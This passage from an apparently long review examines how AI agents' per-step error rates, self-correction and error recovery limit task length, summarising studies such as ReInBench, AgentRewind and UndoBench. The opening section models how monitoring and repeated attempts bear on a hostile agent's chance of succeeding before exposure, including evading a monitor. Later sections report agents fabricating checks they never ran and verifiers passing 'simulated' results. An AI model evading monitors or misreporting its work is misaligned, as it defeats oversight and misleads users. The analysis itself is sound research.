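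A monitor that detects harmful actions as well as mistakes gives stronger protection. Suppose it has a 0.5% chance of stopping the agent at each step, whether or not the agent has made an error. Even a flawless agent would then have only a 50% chance of getting past about 138 steps. This limit holds only if the monitor keeps catching the agent at that rate, which a more skilful agent might be able to prevent.

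### Many attempts

Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. If each run succeeds with probability $q = 1\%$, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent runs is $1-(1-q)^{300}$, or about 95%.

Error recovery can make it practical to complete a long task through repeated attempts when this would otherwise be hopeless. With a 2% error rate per step and no recovery, a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 600 million runs, and a 95% chance of at least one success requires nearly two billion runs. If the agent repairs 90% of its errors, each run has about a 13.5% chance of success, and 21 runs are enough. An agent can also reach a high repair rate within a run if retries carry little penalty. *Recoverability Has a Law* (2026) considers an agent that can retry a tool call up to fifteen times with almost no penalty. Its recovery rate approaches 100%, but it is in effect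 searching by brute force.

The figure for 300 runs is too high if the attempts share a cause of failure. An agent might average 1% because it always succeeds with one plan in a hundred and never with the others. If it picked one plan at random and repeated it 300 times, it would still succeed only 1% of the time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports a milder version of this pattern in repeated attempts at solving mathematics problems and at getting models to comply with harmful requests. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially for a single problem, but more slowly when averaged over many problems, because some have very low success rates. Varying the plan between attempts would reduce this problem.

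How much protection remains depends on what each failure costs. An agent that tests attacks on its own copy of a program can fail thousands of times without anyone noticing, and there unreliability protects people least. Against a live system, suppose each failed run has a probability $d$ of exposing and ending the whole effort. With no other limit on attempts, the chance of succeeding before exposure is

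$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)d}.$$

At $q = 1\%$ and $d = 5\%$, this is about 17%. It rises to about 69% if better recovery increases $q$, the success rate of each run, to 10% while the monitoring stays the same.

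## Experiments on whether reasoning models catch and repair their mistakes

The length of task an agent can complete depends heavily on $r$, the share of its errors that it repairs. Researchers have mostly studied error repair in models that answer questions, usually in mathematics, where they know which answers are wrong and can plant errors. A model answering a question takes no actions, so these experiments measure self-correction, not recovery. They do show how well a model notices a mistake without outside feedback.

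### Reviewing an answer without outside feedback

By 2023, several papers had reported that language models gave better answers after criticising and revising their first ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced much of this improvement to outside help. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review. In one condition, software checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the revisions once the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

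GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the review used the answer key. Without the key, its accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds of review. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama-2's from 62.0% to 36.5%. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, a single review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues tried other wordings of the review request on two of the models, and accuracy still fell.

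Let $F$ be the share of all questions on which the model fixes a wrong answer, and $S$ the share on which it spoils a correct one. If $A_1$ is the accuracy before the review, the accuracy after it is

$$A_2 = A_1 + F - S.$$

The answer key prevented the model from spoiling correct answers, so $S$ was zero. Without the key, GPT-3.5 left about three-quarters of its mathematics answers unchanged, and its changes were more likely to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Poor judgement does more harm to an accurate model, which has more correct answers to spoil. If a model starts at 95% accuracy and a review fixes half of its wrong answers but spoils one in twenty correct ones, its accuracy falls to about 93%.

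Some of the earlier improvements had other causes. One method had several copies of a model debate each other's answers. Huang and colleagues found that it scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses per question, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. In a writing task, the model seemed to benefit from revision only because the request to revise contained instructions missing from the original request. When they put the full instructions in the first request, the model scored 81.8% before revising and 75.1% after.

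### Training models to correct themselves

The models of 2023 had little training in correcting themselves. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to provide it, starting with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model solved 52.6% of a set of harder mathematics problems on its first attempt, but only 41.4% after they asked it to look for a possible mistake and rewrite its solution. It had corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

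Training the model on examples of successful corrections did not help much, for two reasons. The examples contained mistakes the model had made before training, and as it changed, it began to make different ones. It therefore got better at correcting the recorded mistakes but worse at correcting the new ones. It also learned to give its best answer first and then barely change it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, had the second problem too. The model's first and second attempts both became more accurate, but the second improved on the first by no more than before, because a model that is right from the start gets the same reward as one that corrects itself.

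Kumar and colleagues got around this with two stages of training. In the first, they rewarded correct second attempts and penalised the model if its first attempts moved away from those of the original model. It could then earn more only by revising better. In the second stage, they trained both attempts together and added a bonus to the reward for the second:

$$\alpha\,(c_2 - c_1),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant, ideally above 1. Fixing a wrong answer earns the bonus, and spoiling a correct one costs the same amount.

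On mathematics, the trained model scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. Revision raised its score by 4.4 percentage points, whereas before training it had lowered the score by 11.2. The model mostly learned when to leave an answer alone. Spoiling fewer correct answers accounted for 14.4 points of the 15.6-point improvement, and fixing more wrong ones accounted for only 1.2. The model still repaired just 14.5% of its wrong first answers, compared with 9.5% before training.

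The same training improved repair more in programming. Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired about 17% of its faulty programs on one benchmark before the training and about 32% after it, without being able to run any of them. A model trained on worked examples of corrections was almost as good at fixing another model's programs, but its revisions made its own programs slightly worse. Tests that use other models' mistakes can therefore overstate how well a model would repair its own.

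Kumar and colleagues had to design a reward for self-correction. The Chinese company DeepSeek found that something like it could appear without one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes training a model called R1-Zero mainly on problems whose answers software can check. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions. Each received a reward $R_i$ that depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the requested format. The training then made a solution more or less likely according to how its reward compared with the others:

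$$\frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_{16})}.$$

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of good reasoning to learn from. A solution that makes a mistake, goes back and reaches the right answer earns the full reward, so this training can make backtracking more common even though the reward doesn't specifically target it. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew much longer, and at one point its use of the word "wait" increased suddenly. In one example, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment", the model was working through an equation with nested square roots when it broke off, wrote that it was having an aha moment, and went back to the original equation.

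This doesn't show that better repair caused the rise in accuracy, because training also rewards solutions that are right from the start. Reinforcement learning may not have created self-reflection either, since *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites work that found instances of it at epoch 0, the beginning of training.

### Whether visible backtracking repairs answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep reasoning, writing "wait" or "let me double-check" before committing to it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They had another language model mark every place in the reasoning where a possible answer appeared, so that they could compare each answer with the next. People who checked a sample judged 94% of the marks correct.

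More than 90% of the passages between one answer and the next confirmed the earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one. The reasoning after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the models' output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more mistakes to correct.

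These figures understate how often models repair their mistakes. Many of the passages followed an answer that was already correct, so there was nothing to repair. If 80% of a model's first answers are correct, a gain of 3 points means it repaired at least 15% of the wrong ones. Kang and colleagues also count only what happens after the first answer. If a model notices and fixes a bad step before reaching any answer, their method records a correct first answer and no repair.

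Their training experiment provides stronger evidence. They trained two small models on a reasoning model's solutions, which were cut off after the first answer in some training sets and after as many as six in others. The total amount of text was the same. Models trained on six answers per solution scored about 4 points higher than those trained on one, but 3.75 points of the improvement came from better first answers and only 0.3 from the checking that followed. Training on text full of double-checking can evidently make a model more accurate while hardly improving its ability to repair mistakes.

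*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines changes of direction within a model's reasoning, whether or not the model had already reached an answer. It reports that these changes were rare and that solutions containing them were less often correct. More capable models from outside the study showed the same pattern. This comparison alone does not show that changing direction did any harm, because a model is more likely to change direction on problems it finds difficult, and it would do worse on those anyway.

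The timing of backtracking also seems to matter. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analysed 6,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote to 60 AIME problems. A single early correction was often compatible with success, while repeated reversals late in a solution were a more plausible sign that further reasoning was achieving little. More backtracking could therefore mean that a model repairs more mistakes or that it gets stuck more often.

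Backtracking was more clearly useful in a model that reasons in internal numerical states instead of words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer to a multiple-choice question the model favoured at each step. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for several steps and then switched to another. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest, and 52% of the switches ended at the correct answer. The model usually abandoned the wrong option whose wording was closest to the question, which suggests it was correcting a superficial first impression.

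The word "wait" is a poor guide to whether a model is catching or repairing a mistake. *Oops, Wait* (2026) measured the probability a model assigned to its answer as it reasoned, and found that this probability often jumped at a particular point. "Wait" typically introduced a reconsideration before the jump, but afterwards it generally preceded a double-check or a summary of a solution the model had already found.

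*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracked models' use of "wait" during reinforcement learning. As training went on, models wrote "wait" more readily when nothing was wrong, but their use of it also became more sensitive to real errors. The researchers then inserted either "Wait," or the neutral word "Next," after a correct step. By the end of training, "Wait," led the model to change the numbers in its reasoning no more often than "Next," did (estimated difference −1.2 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −4.5 to 2.0). Yet judges who labelled the text that followed saw a revision 15.3 percentage points more often after "Wait,". Counts of self-correction based on how the reasoning reads therefore probably include many passages that look like corrections but change no numbers.

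### Planting errors in the reasoning

Models backtrack more on hard problems, so researchers can control for difficulty by planting an error and comparing the same problem with and without it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into models' written reasoning, and the models often still gave the correct final answer.

That result doesn't establish that they repaired the error, because a model can also reach the right answer by ignoring the faulty step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes repairing an error from ignoring it. The model explicitly corrected the planted error in 66.3% of cases on a sarcasm-recognition task and 54.4% on film recommendations. On arithmetic and logical expressions, it almost never did so. Instead, it either followed the error to a wrong answer or worked out the right answer independently. An automatic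 judge had counted some of the independent calculations as corrections, but human labels for 500 cases did not support this.

Ignoring a faulty step works when the model can recompute everything from the original question. It helps less when an agent has already changed a file based on that step, because the file stays changed.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were significantly worse at correcting errors in their own output than errors that came from outside. Errors from outside prompted 180% more words that signal a correction on one set of problems, and 74% more on another. Adding "Wait" after a model's own wrong output made it more likely to correct itself, so the researchers concluded that the models had this ability but it was inactive.

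This is compatible with the results in *Inherited, Not Invented*, where "Wait," came after a correct step. A prompt to look again can help a model correct a wrong step without making it change a right one. If the model already has this ability, a harness might bring it out with little effort, for example by showing the agent's work to a second copy of the model as if someone else had written it. Tests of a model on its own would then underestimate how well an agent built from it can correct itself.

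### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested detection, location and repair separately in three models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li collected each model's wrong answers and asked the model whether each solution was correct. In separate tests, Li asked the model to check and correct its solution, either unaided or with a hint it had produced itself about which step was wrong.

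| Model | First answers correct | Errors detected | Errors repaired unaided | Errors repaired with a hint | All answers still wrong after unaided repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 56.7% | 16.7% (5 of 30) | 26.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 81.5% | 26.8% (45 of 168) | 15.5% | 24.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 10.1% | 29.1% (43 of 148) | 12.8% | 21.0% |

Li calls it a paradox that the most accurate model, DeepSeek-Chat, repaired the smallest share of its errors. But DeepSeek-Chat also had by far the fewest errors to repair. The last column, calculated from Li's counts, shows the share of answers still wrong. This is the error rate multiplied by the unrepaired share, the same product $e(1-r)$ that limits the length of task an agent can complete. For DeepSeek-Chat it is 6% × 83.3%, or 5%, and for GPT-3.5 it is 33.6% × 73.2%, or about 25%. GPT-3.5 would have had to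 repair 85% of its errors to match DeepSeek-Chat.

The difference in repair rates between DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-3.5 may be due to chance. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, and if it had repaired three more, its rate would have matched GPT-3.5's. The 95% confidence intervals run from 6% to 35% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 20% to 34% for GPT-3.5.

Li's explanation for the difference, if it is real, is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. About 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. Most of DeepSeek-Chat's errors came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. A second look is more likely to catch a slip than a misunderstanding. However, each model classified its own errors, and a model that misunderstood a problem may also misunderstand why it went wrong.

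The result also doesn't show that DeepSeek-Chat was worse at repair, because it had already solved most of the problems that GPT-3.5 got wrong, and its remaining errors were on harder ones. A fair comparison would give both models the same mistakes. The selection effect still matters for long tasks, because the repair rate $r$ can fall as a model improves. A forecast that lowers the error rate but holds $r$ constant would then overestimate the length of tasks that agents can manage.

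Models that did better on one of the three abilities did not necessarily do better on the others. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only a tenth of its errors but repaired nearly three times as many, probably because it sometimes solved the problem afresh and got it right. GPT-3.5 recognised most of its errors and repaired about a quarter of them. Its high detection rate is hard to interpret because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

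Two of the three models repaired fewer errors with hints, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired eight with a hint and five without, although the paper states that the hints hurt all three. The hints given to the other two may have pointed to the wrong step, since *AhaPro* (2026) notes earlier work in which supplying the location of an error improved correction. Models may therefore have a separate weakness in locating errors, which a test or an error message could make up for.

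Li also let the models check and solve each problem again for up to three rounds. GPT-3.5 then repaired 67.9% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 60.8%, but DeepSeek-Chat only 20.0%. These rates overstate how well the method works, because the models revised only wrong answers and so could not spoil correct ones, which Huang and colleagues had found to be the main danger. The study is also weak evidence about current agents, because none of the three models was a reasoning model like R1.

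### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues, whose formula relates accuracy per step to the length of a task, also tested how mistakes already in a model's record affect its later steps. They chose a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm", worth 88, and "coach", worth −31, the correct replies are 88 and 57.

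Sinha and colleagues first tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, telling them to reply with the total and no reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. The models could easily look up numbers or add pairs of numbers when tested on each task separately, so their errors seemed to come from keeping track of the total while doing both.

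The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues judged each update against the previous total, even if that total was wrong. If a model wrongly reports 60 and the next word is worth 10, a reply of 70 counts as correct. Errors carried over in the total therefore could not explain the decline. The growing length of the record might have confused the models, or they might have been reacting to the mistakes in it.

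To separate these possibilities, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They varied the share of wrong replies while keeping the length of the record the same. Some models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with no mistakes in the record, so length does have an effect. But accuracy fell further as the share of planted mistakes rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones.

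Making the models larger nearly eliminated errors at turn 100 when the record contained no mistakes, but even very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 became less accurate as the number of planted mistakes increased. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

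Asking models to check themselves had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues told them to verify the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma3 models, which wrote out their reasoning in this test, did better at first, but the checking filled their context windows and they collapsed sooner than they would have without it. Checking every step can therefore use up context that an agent needs to finish a long task.

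### Why thinking removed the effect

The Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before each reply, a behavior trained through reinforcement learning. Self-conditioning disappeared in this mode. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of what share of the earlier replies was wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. Alternatively, the models may have been less influenced by earlier turns because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the record, leaving only the replies. Sinha and colleagues also read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

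Two further tests bear on this but don't settle it. Models without thinking did better when Sinha and colleagues showed them only the most recent turns, which supports the second explanation. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning without this kind of training still showed self-conditioning, which seems to favour the first. But their earlier reasoning had to stay in the record, because otherwise they stopped reasoning after a few turns, so they differed from the Qwen3 models in both their training and what stayed in the record. A cleaner test would keep a thinking model's earlier reasoning in the record, with errors planted in it.

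If the protection came from the training, it should carry over to agents that need to remember their past actions, such as which files they changed and why, but it will be weaker for those agents if it came from ignoring the past. Some harnesses could still reproduce it by replacing the record of failed attempts with a short, correct summary of the current state, though an error in that summary would be harder to notice.

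The thinking models did not self-condition, since they made no more mistakes than usual after a history of errors, but the experiment did not measure whether they went back and corrected those errors. The result shows that $e$ in the recovery formula can stay constant over a run, but it provides little evidence about $r$.

### How many steps a model can manage in one reply

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once, asked for a single total, and searched for the largest number of words at which a model was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 handled more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and GPT-5 2,176. These results are from 2025, and those for the leading models are based on only 20 to 50 attempts at each length.

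If every step had the same independent chance of an error that survived into the answer, that chance would be, by the formula, about one in 9,800 for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4. Errors that the model noticed and fixed while reasoning would not count, so these scores, like time horizons, don't show whether a model makes fewer errors or repairs more of them.

Adding up a list is also an unusual long task because a model could in principle do many of the additions at the same time. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with multiplying 2 × 2 matrices (small tables of numbers), which probably allows fewer simultaneous steps. Without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices. Reasoning again helped a great deal, so its benefit is not limited to addition.

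Both tests leave out most of what makes agents' work difficult. The models had a complete plan, a single right answer at each step and an environment that could not change. An agent on a real job may have several good plans, each with a different number of steps. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world tasks but not sufficient. They also note that they scored a run as a failure after its first mistake, even if the model later corrected it.

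They did look for self-conditioning in more realistic work, using failed runs that other researchers had already annotated. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent might also repeat itself because it faces the same obstacle and knows no other way past it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to remove the earlier mistakes from the record of such a run and see whether the agent did better.

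## Studies of agents recovering from their own errors

To measure error recovery rather than self-correction, researchers have to find the step where an agent's action went wrong and the step, if any, where the agent fixed the error. Duan and colleagues did this for 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs and published the results in October 2026 as a dataset called ReInBench.

### Finding errors in recorded runs

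Duan and colleagues looked for mistakes that agents had made in existing runs, rather than planting errors. Of these runs, 986 came from OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks in browsers and desktop programs, such as editing documents and spreadsheets. The agents in them used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. The other 273 came from Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on websites. In those runs, an agent called SeeAct used GPT-5.

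Two newer language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, read each run separately and marked the errors. For each error they also wrote a recovery criterion, an observable state showing that the error no longer blocked the task. An agent counted as recovered at the first step that met the criterion, whether it had undone the mistake or found a valid way around it. Three researchers (two doctoral students and a master's student) then each checked every label. Where the models had disagreed, the three reread the whole run and relabelled it together.

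This is more human checking than most studies of agents' runs have had, but the researchers could see the models' labels and explanations while they checked, which may have swayed them. They were also less likely to find an error that both models had missed. Errors that are hard for a reader to spot are probably hard for the agent too, so the true recovery rate may be somewhat lower than reported.

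### How often and how fast agents recover

The recovery rate was 54.8% on desktop tasks (659 of 1,202 errors) and 32.8% on Web tasks (66 of 201). The Web runs used a different model and a different agent, and their records contained no screenshots, so the labellers had less evidence to confirm a recovery. The gap therefore does not show that errors are harder to recover from on websites.

The typical recovery took two or three steps, though a few took dozens. When an agent visibly recognised its error, it usually did so within about one step, but the time it then took to fix the error varied much more. On desktop tasks, 73.3% of these recoveries came within two steps of the recognition. The timings exclude errors the agent never recovered from, so they provide little evidence of how often agents fail to notice a mistake.

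A recovery rate also depends heavily on which errors researchers count. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares the software around agents, reports that agents recovered from 89.8% of the tool errors labelled in a general sample of runs. A failed tool call usually produces an error message, but text typed into the wrong field may not. In the same analysis, 403 of the 1,400 runs that received full marks still contained an error.

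Duan and colleagues also studied agents that recovered from one error and then made another. The agents recovered from the second error in 76.0% of cases when it was of the same type as the first, and in 47.5% when it was of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. That is plausible, but the types of error that an agent has already repaired may also be easier to repair in general.

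### Repairing errors and completing the task

In ReInBench, 727 runs contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% of those where they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those where they repaired none.

Repairing some errors was no better than repairing none, partly because a single unrepaired error can make a task fail. If an agent fixes a wrong formula in a spreadsheet but saves the file under the wrong name, the task still fails. The groups also differ because a run needs at least two errors to be in the group with some repairs, while the group with no repairs includes runs whose only error was too minor to affect the result.

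The jump to 60.0% is consistent with recovery causing success but doesn't prove it. Easy tasks make errors easier to repair and success more likely for other reasons, and more capable models tend to do better at both repairing errors and completing tasks. The causation can also run partly the other way, because an agent that completes a task has usually had to fix its errors along the way, and a labeller who sees a run end well may judge earlier mistakes more leniently. Even when agents repaired every labelled error, 40% of runs failed. To isolate the effect of recovery, researchers would have to start agents from the same faulty state many times and change only how they can recover.

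### Repairs that leave the cause in place

The errors in ReInBench are often local, such as a click on the wrong field. Long tasks also fail because agents form false beliefs, which they seem much worse at correcting. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the original fault was most often a wrong decision made with adequate information (42%) or a fabrication (26%), such as the agent reporting a check it never carried out.

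An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged an error in 29 of these runs, and 34 runs included some response to the error. None of the responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the error, so a loop that had seemed to end came back in another form. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

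These runs all failed, so they give no recovery rate, but they suggest a weakness in how Duan and colleagues count recoveries. In ReInBench, an error that recurs after a repair is recorded as a new entry. An agent that keeps escaping the same loop and falling back into it would be credited with a new recovery each time, without getting closer to its goal.

Wang and colleagues judged from the records that an independent reviewer could have caught the error in 74% of the runs by reading the evidence the agents had ignored. Nobody has tested this by rerunning the agents with such a reviewer.

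### A small model's lower recovery rate

The results of the preliminary experiment in *ReflectPO* were much less favourable. Qwen3-8B made an error on 19.49% of its steps and later recovered from 18.74% of those errors. It corrected all of its errors in 14.19% of the runs that contained any. On τ²-Bench, the harder of the two benchmarks, where the model deals with a simulated user, it did so in only 3.37% of such runs.

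The 18.74% recovery rate for Qwen3-8B in *ReflectPO* should not be read as part of a trend with the 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Duan and colleagues report on the tasks they compared directly. *ReflectPO* counts erroneous steps, while Duan and colleagues treat a string of failed attempts at the same thing as one error. Suppose an agent makes one slip that it fixes at once and later repeats a useless command nine times without ever finding the right one. It has recovered from one error in two by Duan and colleagues' method, but from only one erroneous step in ten by *ReflectPO*'s.

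The tasks and the labelling differ as well. Qwen3-8B called software tools directly rather than working through a screen, and another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, labelled its runs. More importantly, Qwen3-8B is a small model from the same year as the two Claude models. If it really does recover less often, the difference reflects its size more than progress over time.

The low rate is also only a starting point, because developers can train for recovery. The method in *ReflectPO* takes a run that went badly, restores the environment to a point after the mistake and inserts a hint from a stronger model about what to reconsider. The small model then continues from there. If the original run earned a reward $r$ and the new one earns $\tilde{r}$, the training makes the new actions more or less likely according to

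$$\frac{\tilde{r} - r}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is a scaling factor and the result stays between −1 and 1. The agent thus earns credit only for doing better than it did before, much like the bonus that Kumar and colleagues used for second attempts at mathematics problems. The training step removes the hint from the text, so that the model learns to change course without one. The trained model beat several other training methods in most of the areas tested.

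### Recovery supplied by the harness

The experiments on AgentRewind come closer to the test that ReInBench cannot provide. Zhuang and colleagues collected 50 runs in which an agent using GPT-5.4 had failed the same requirement five times in a row. They made two identical copies of each stuck state and asked the agent in both to try a different approach. In one copy the agent could only work forwards, and in the other it could also return to an earlier checkpoint. It completed the task in 8% of the forward-only copies and 30% of the copies that allowed rewinding. Since everything else was the same, the ability to rewind caused the difference.

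Across all 82 engineering assignments, the rewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. The gains were 23 and 16 percentage points in two other harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

One task shows why rewinding to an earlier point can work better than repairing the damage or restarting. An agent using GPT-5.4 mini had to fix a library for reading astronomical images, then catalogue a folder that included six deliberately damaged test files. It fixed the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. When the agent could only go forwards, it made new damaged files that didn't match the originals. When it restarted, it got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library, and 26 attempts did not produce a complete solution. When it could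 rewind, it returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and finished the task.

The agent has to rewind its files and its memory together. Zhuang and colleagues tried a version that restored the earlier context but not the files, so the agent worked from a record that no longer matched its surroundings. The success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rewind. When they left out the summary of what the agent had learned, the rate was 51.2%, probably because the agent tended to repeat the same mistake.

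The agents made these gains with feedback that most agents lack. After each submission, the benchmark reported the first requirement the agent had failed, so the agent did not have to discover for itself that something was wrong. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents mostly ignored evidence of their errors, and being able to rewind does not help an agent that has not noticed its error.

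As far as public records show, ordinary users have had much worse results with such tools. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviewed 38 harnesses and runtimes that people use and 12 research prototypes. The review found 128 public reports of someone relying on a recovery mechanism in a real run. The run fully recovered in 19 reports, partly recovered in 54 and failed to recover in 45, and the outcome was unclear in the other 10. Resuming from a checkpoint led to a full recovery in 1 of 27 reports, and rolling back changes did so in 1 of 15. When one user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit, they also lost uncommitted work of their own. In Kilo Code, another harness, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its helpers.

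Hapuarachchi points out that 98 of the 128 reports rest only on GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks, and that successful recoveries mostly go unreported. The 85% figure therefore can't be read as the rate at which recovery fails. Another limitation is that language models did the first rounds of coding and one person checked the results. Still, the review found no public report of anyone using the prototypes with the strongest guarantees in real work. None of the 38 systems in use could reverse what an agent had already done in an outside service, for example by refunding a payment. The software that people use therefore lags well behind what Zhuang and colleagues achieved in the laboratory, though a skilled developer could close the gap.

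### Separating task skill from recovery skill

An agent that fails after a fault may have been unable to do the task in the first place. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separated the two by running every task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. Let $C_i$ be 1 if the agent completes task $i$ without the fault and 0 otherwise, and let $F_i$ be the same for the run with the fault. Their measure of recovery is

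$$\frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i},$$

the share of the tasks an agent can normally do that it still completes when something goes wrong.

The main fault tested was a lost confirmation. For example, a payment service charges a customer for a renewal, but its reply never reaches the agent. If the agent retries the payment, it charges the customer twice, which counts as a failure. This tests recovery from a fault in the agent's environment, but an agent that retries carelessly makes an error of its own.

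Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the 2,880 normal runs and recovered in 46.7% of the cases where they could do the task. Two newer commercial models, tested with a harness that simply retried failed calls, were about as good at the tasks but recovered less often. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81.0% of its normal runs and recovered in 21.1% of cases, while GLM-5.2 completed 77.1% and recovered in 21.9%. With the same harness, the Llama models recovered in 42.8% of cases.

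This does not show that recovery is getting worse. The test used only 12 different workflows, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recovery rate runs from about 3% to 44%. The results also depended far more on the design of the services than on the model. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise and ignore repeated requests, the two commercial models recovered in 97.2% of cases. When the connection failed before the service had changed anything, so retrying was harmless, they recovered in 78.4%.

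Interruptions halfway through a change were the hardest to handle. Blind retries never worked on the four workflows where Sah and colleagues could test this. Checking the state of the service before retrying worked in one workflow, where the agent saw that the new service already existed and went on to the next stage. It did not help with an interrupted Git operation, because a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt and the agent had no permitted way to fix the problem.

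The recovery rate $r$ in the formula for long tasks therefore depends on outside services as well as on the model and its harness. For example, it can rise when a payment company changes its interface and fall when an agent moves to a service not designed for retries.

### Sessions without resets

Nearly all of these studies give the agent a fresh environment for each task, whereas in ordinary use files, notes and old mistakes carry over from one task to the next. *No Reset*, a paper by Romain Froger and colleagues described in Voss's *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (2026), turned a general-assistant benchmark and a programming benchmark into sequences of tasks without resets. Agents that did well on single tasks became less reliable as context, files and errors built up. Training on whole sequences made them more reliable, and the improvement carried over to kinds of work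 they had not trained on. Voss's article gives no success rates, so the size of either effect is unclear.

Other results suggest that state carried over from earlier work can help agents as well as harm them. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared agents that kept their state between research tasks with agents that started each task afresh. The first group generally found useful solutions earlier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved enough to come close to stronger models.

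*LongDS-Bench* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two. It reset the environment once midway through long data-analysis tasks and found that this helped agents that had been doing badly and hurt those that had been doing well. This makes sense because a reset clears away accumulated errors and progress alike. But some of the pattern may be a statistical artefact, because the study grouped tasks by accuracy on the same turns it then compared, and tasks with unusually low scores would tend to improve on a second run anyway. Agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on, which left less room for checking earlier work.

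### Change across model generations

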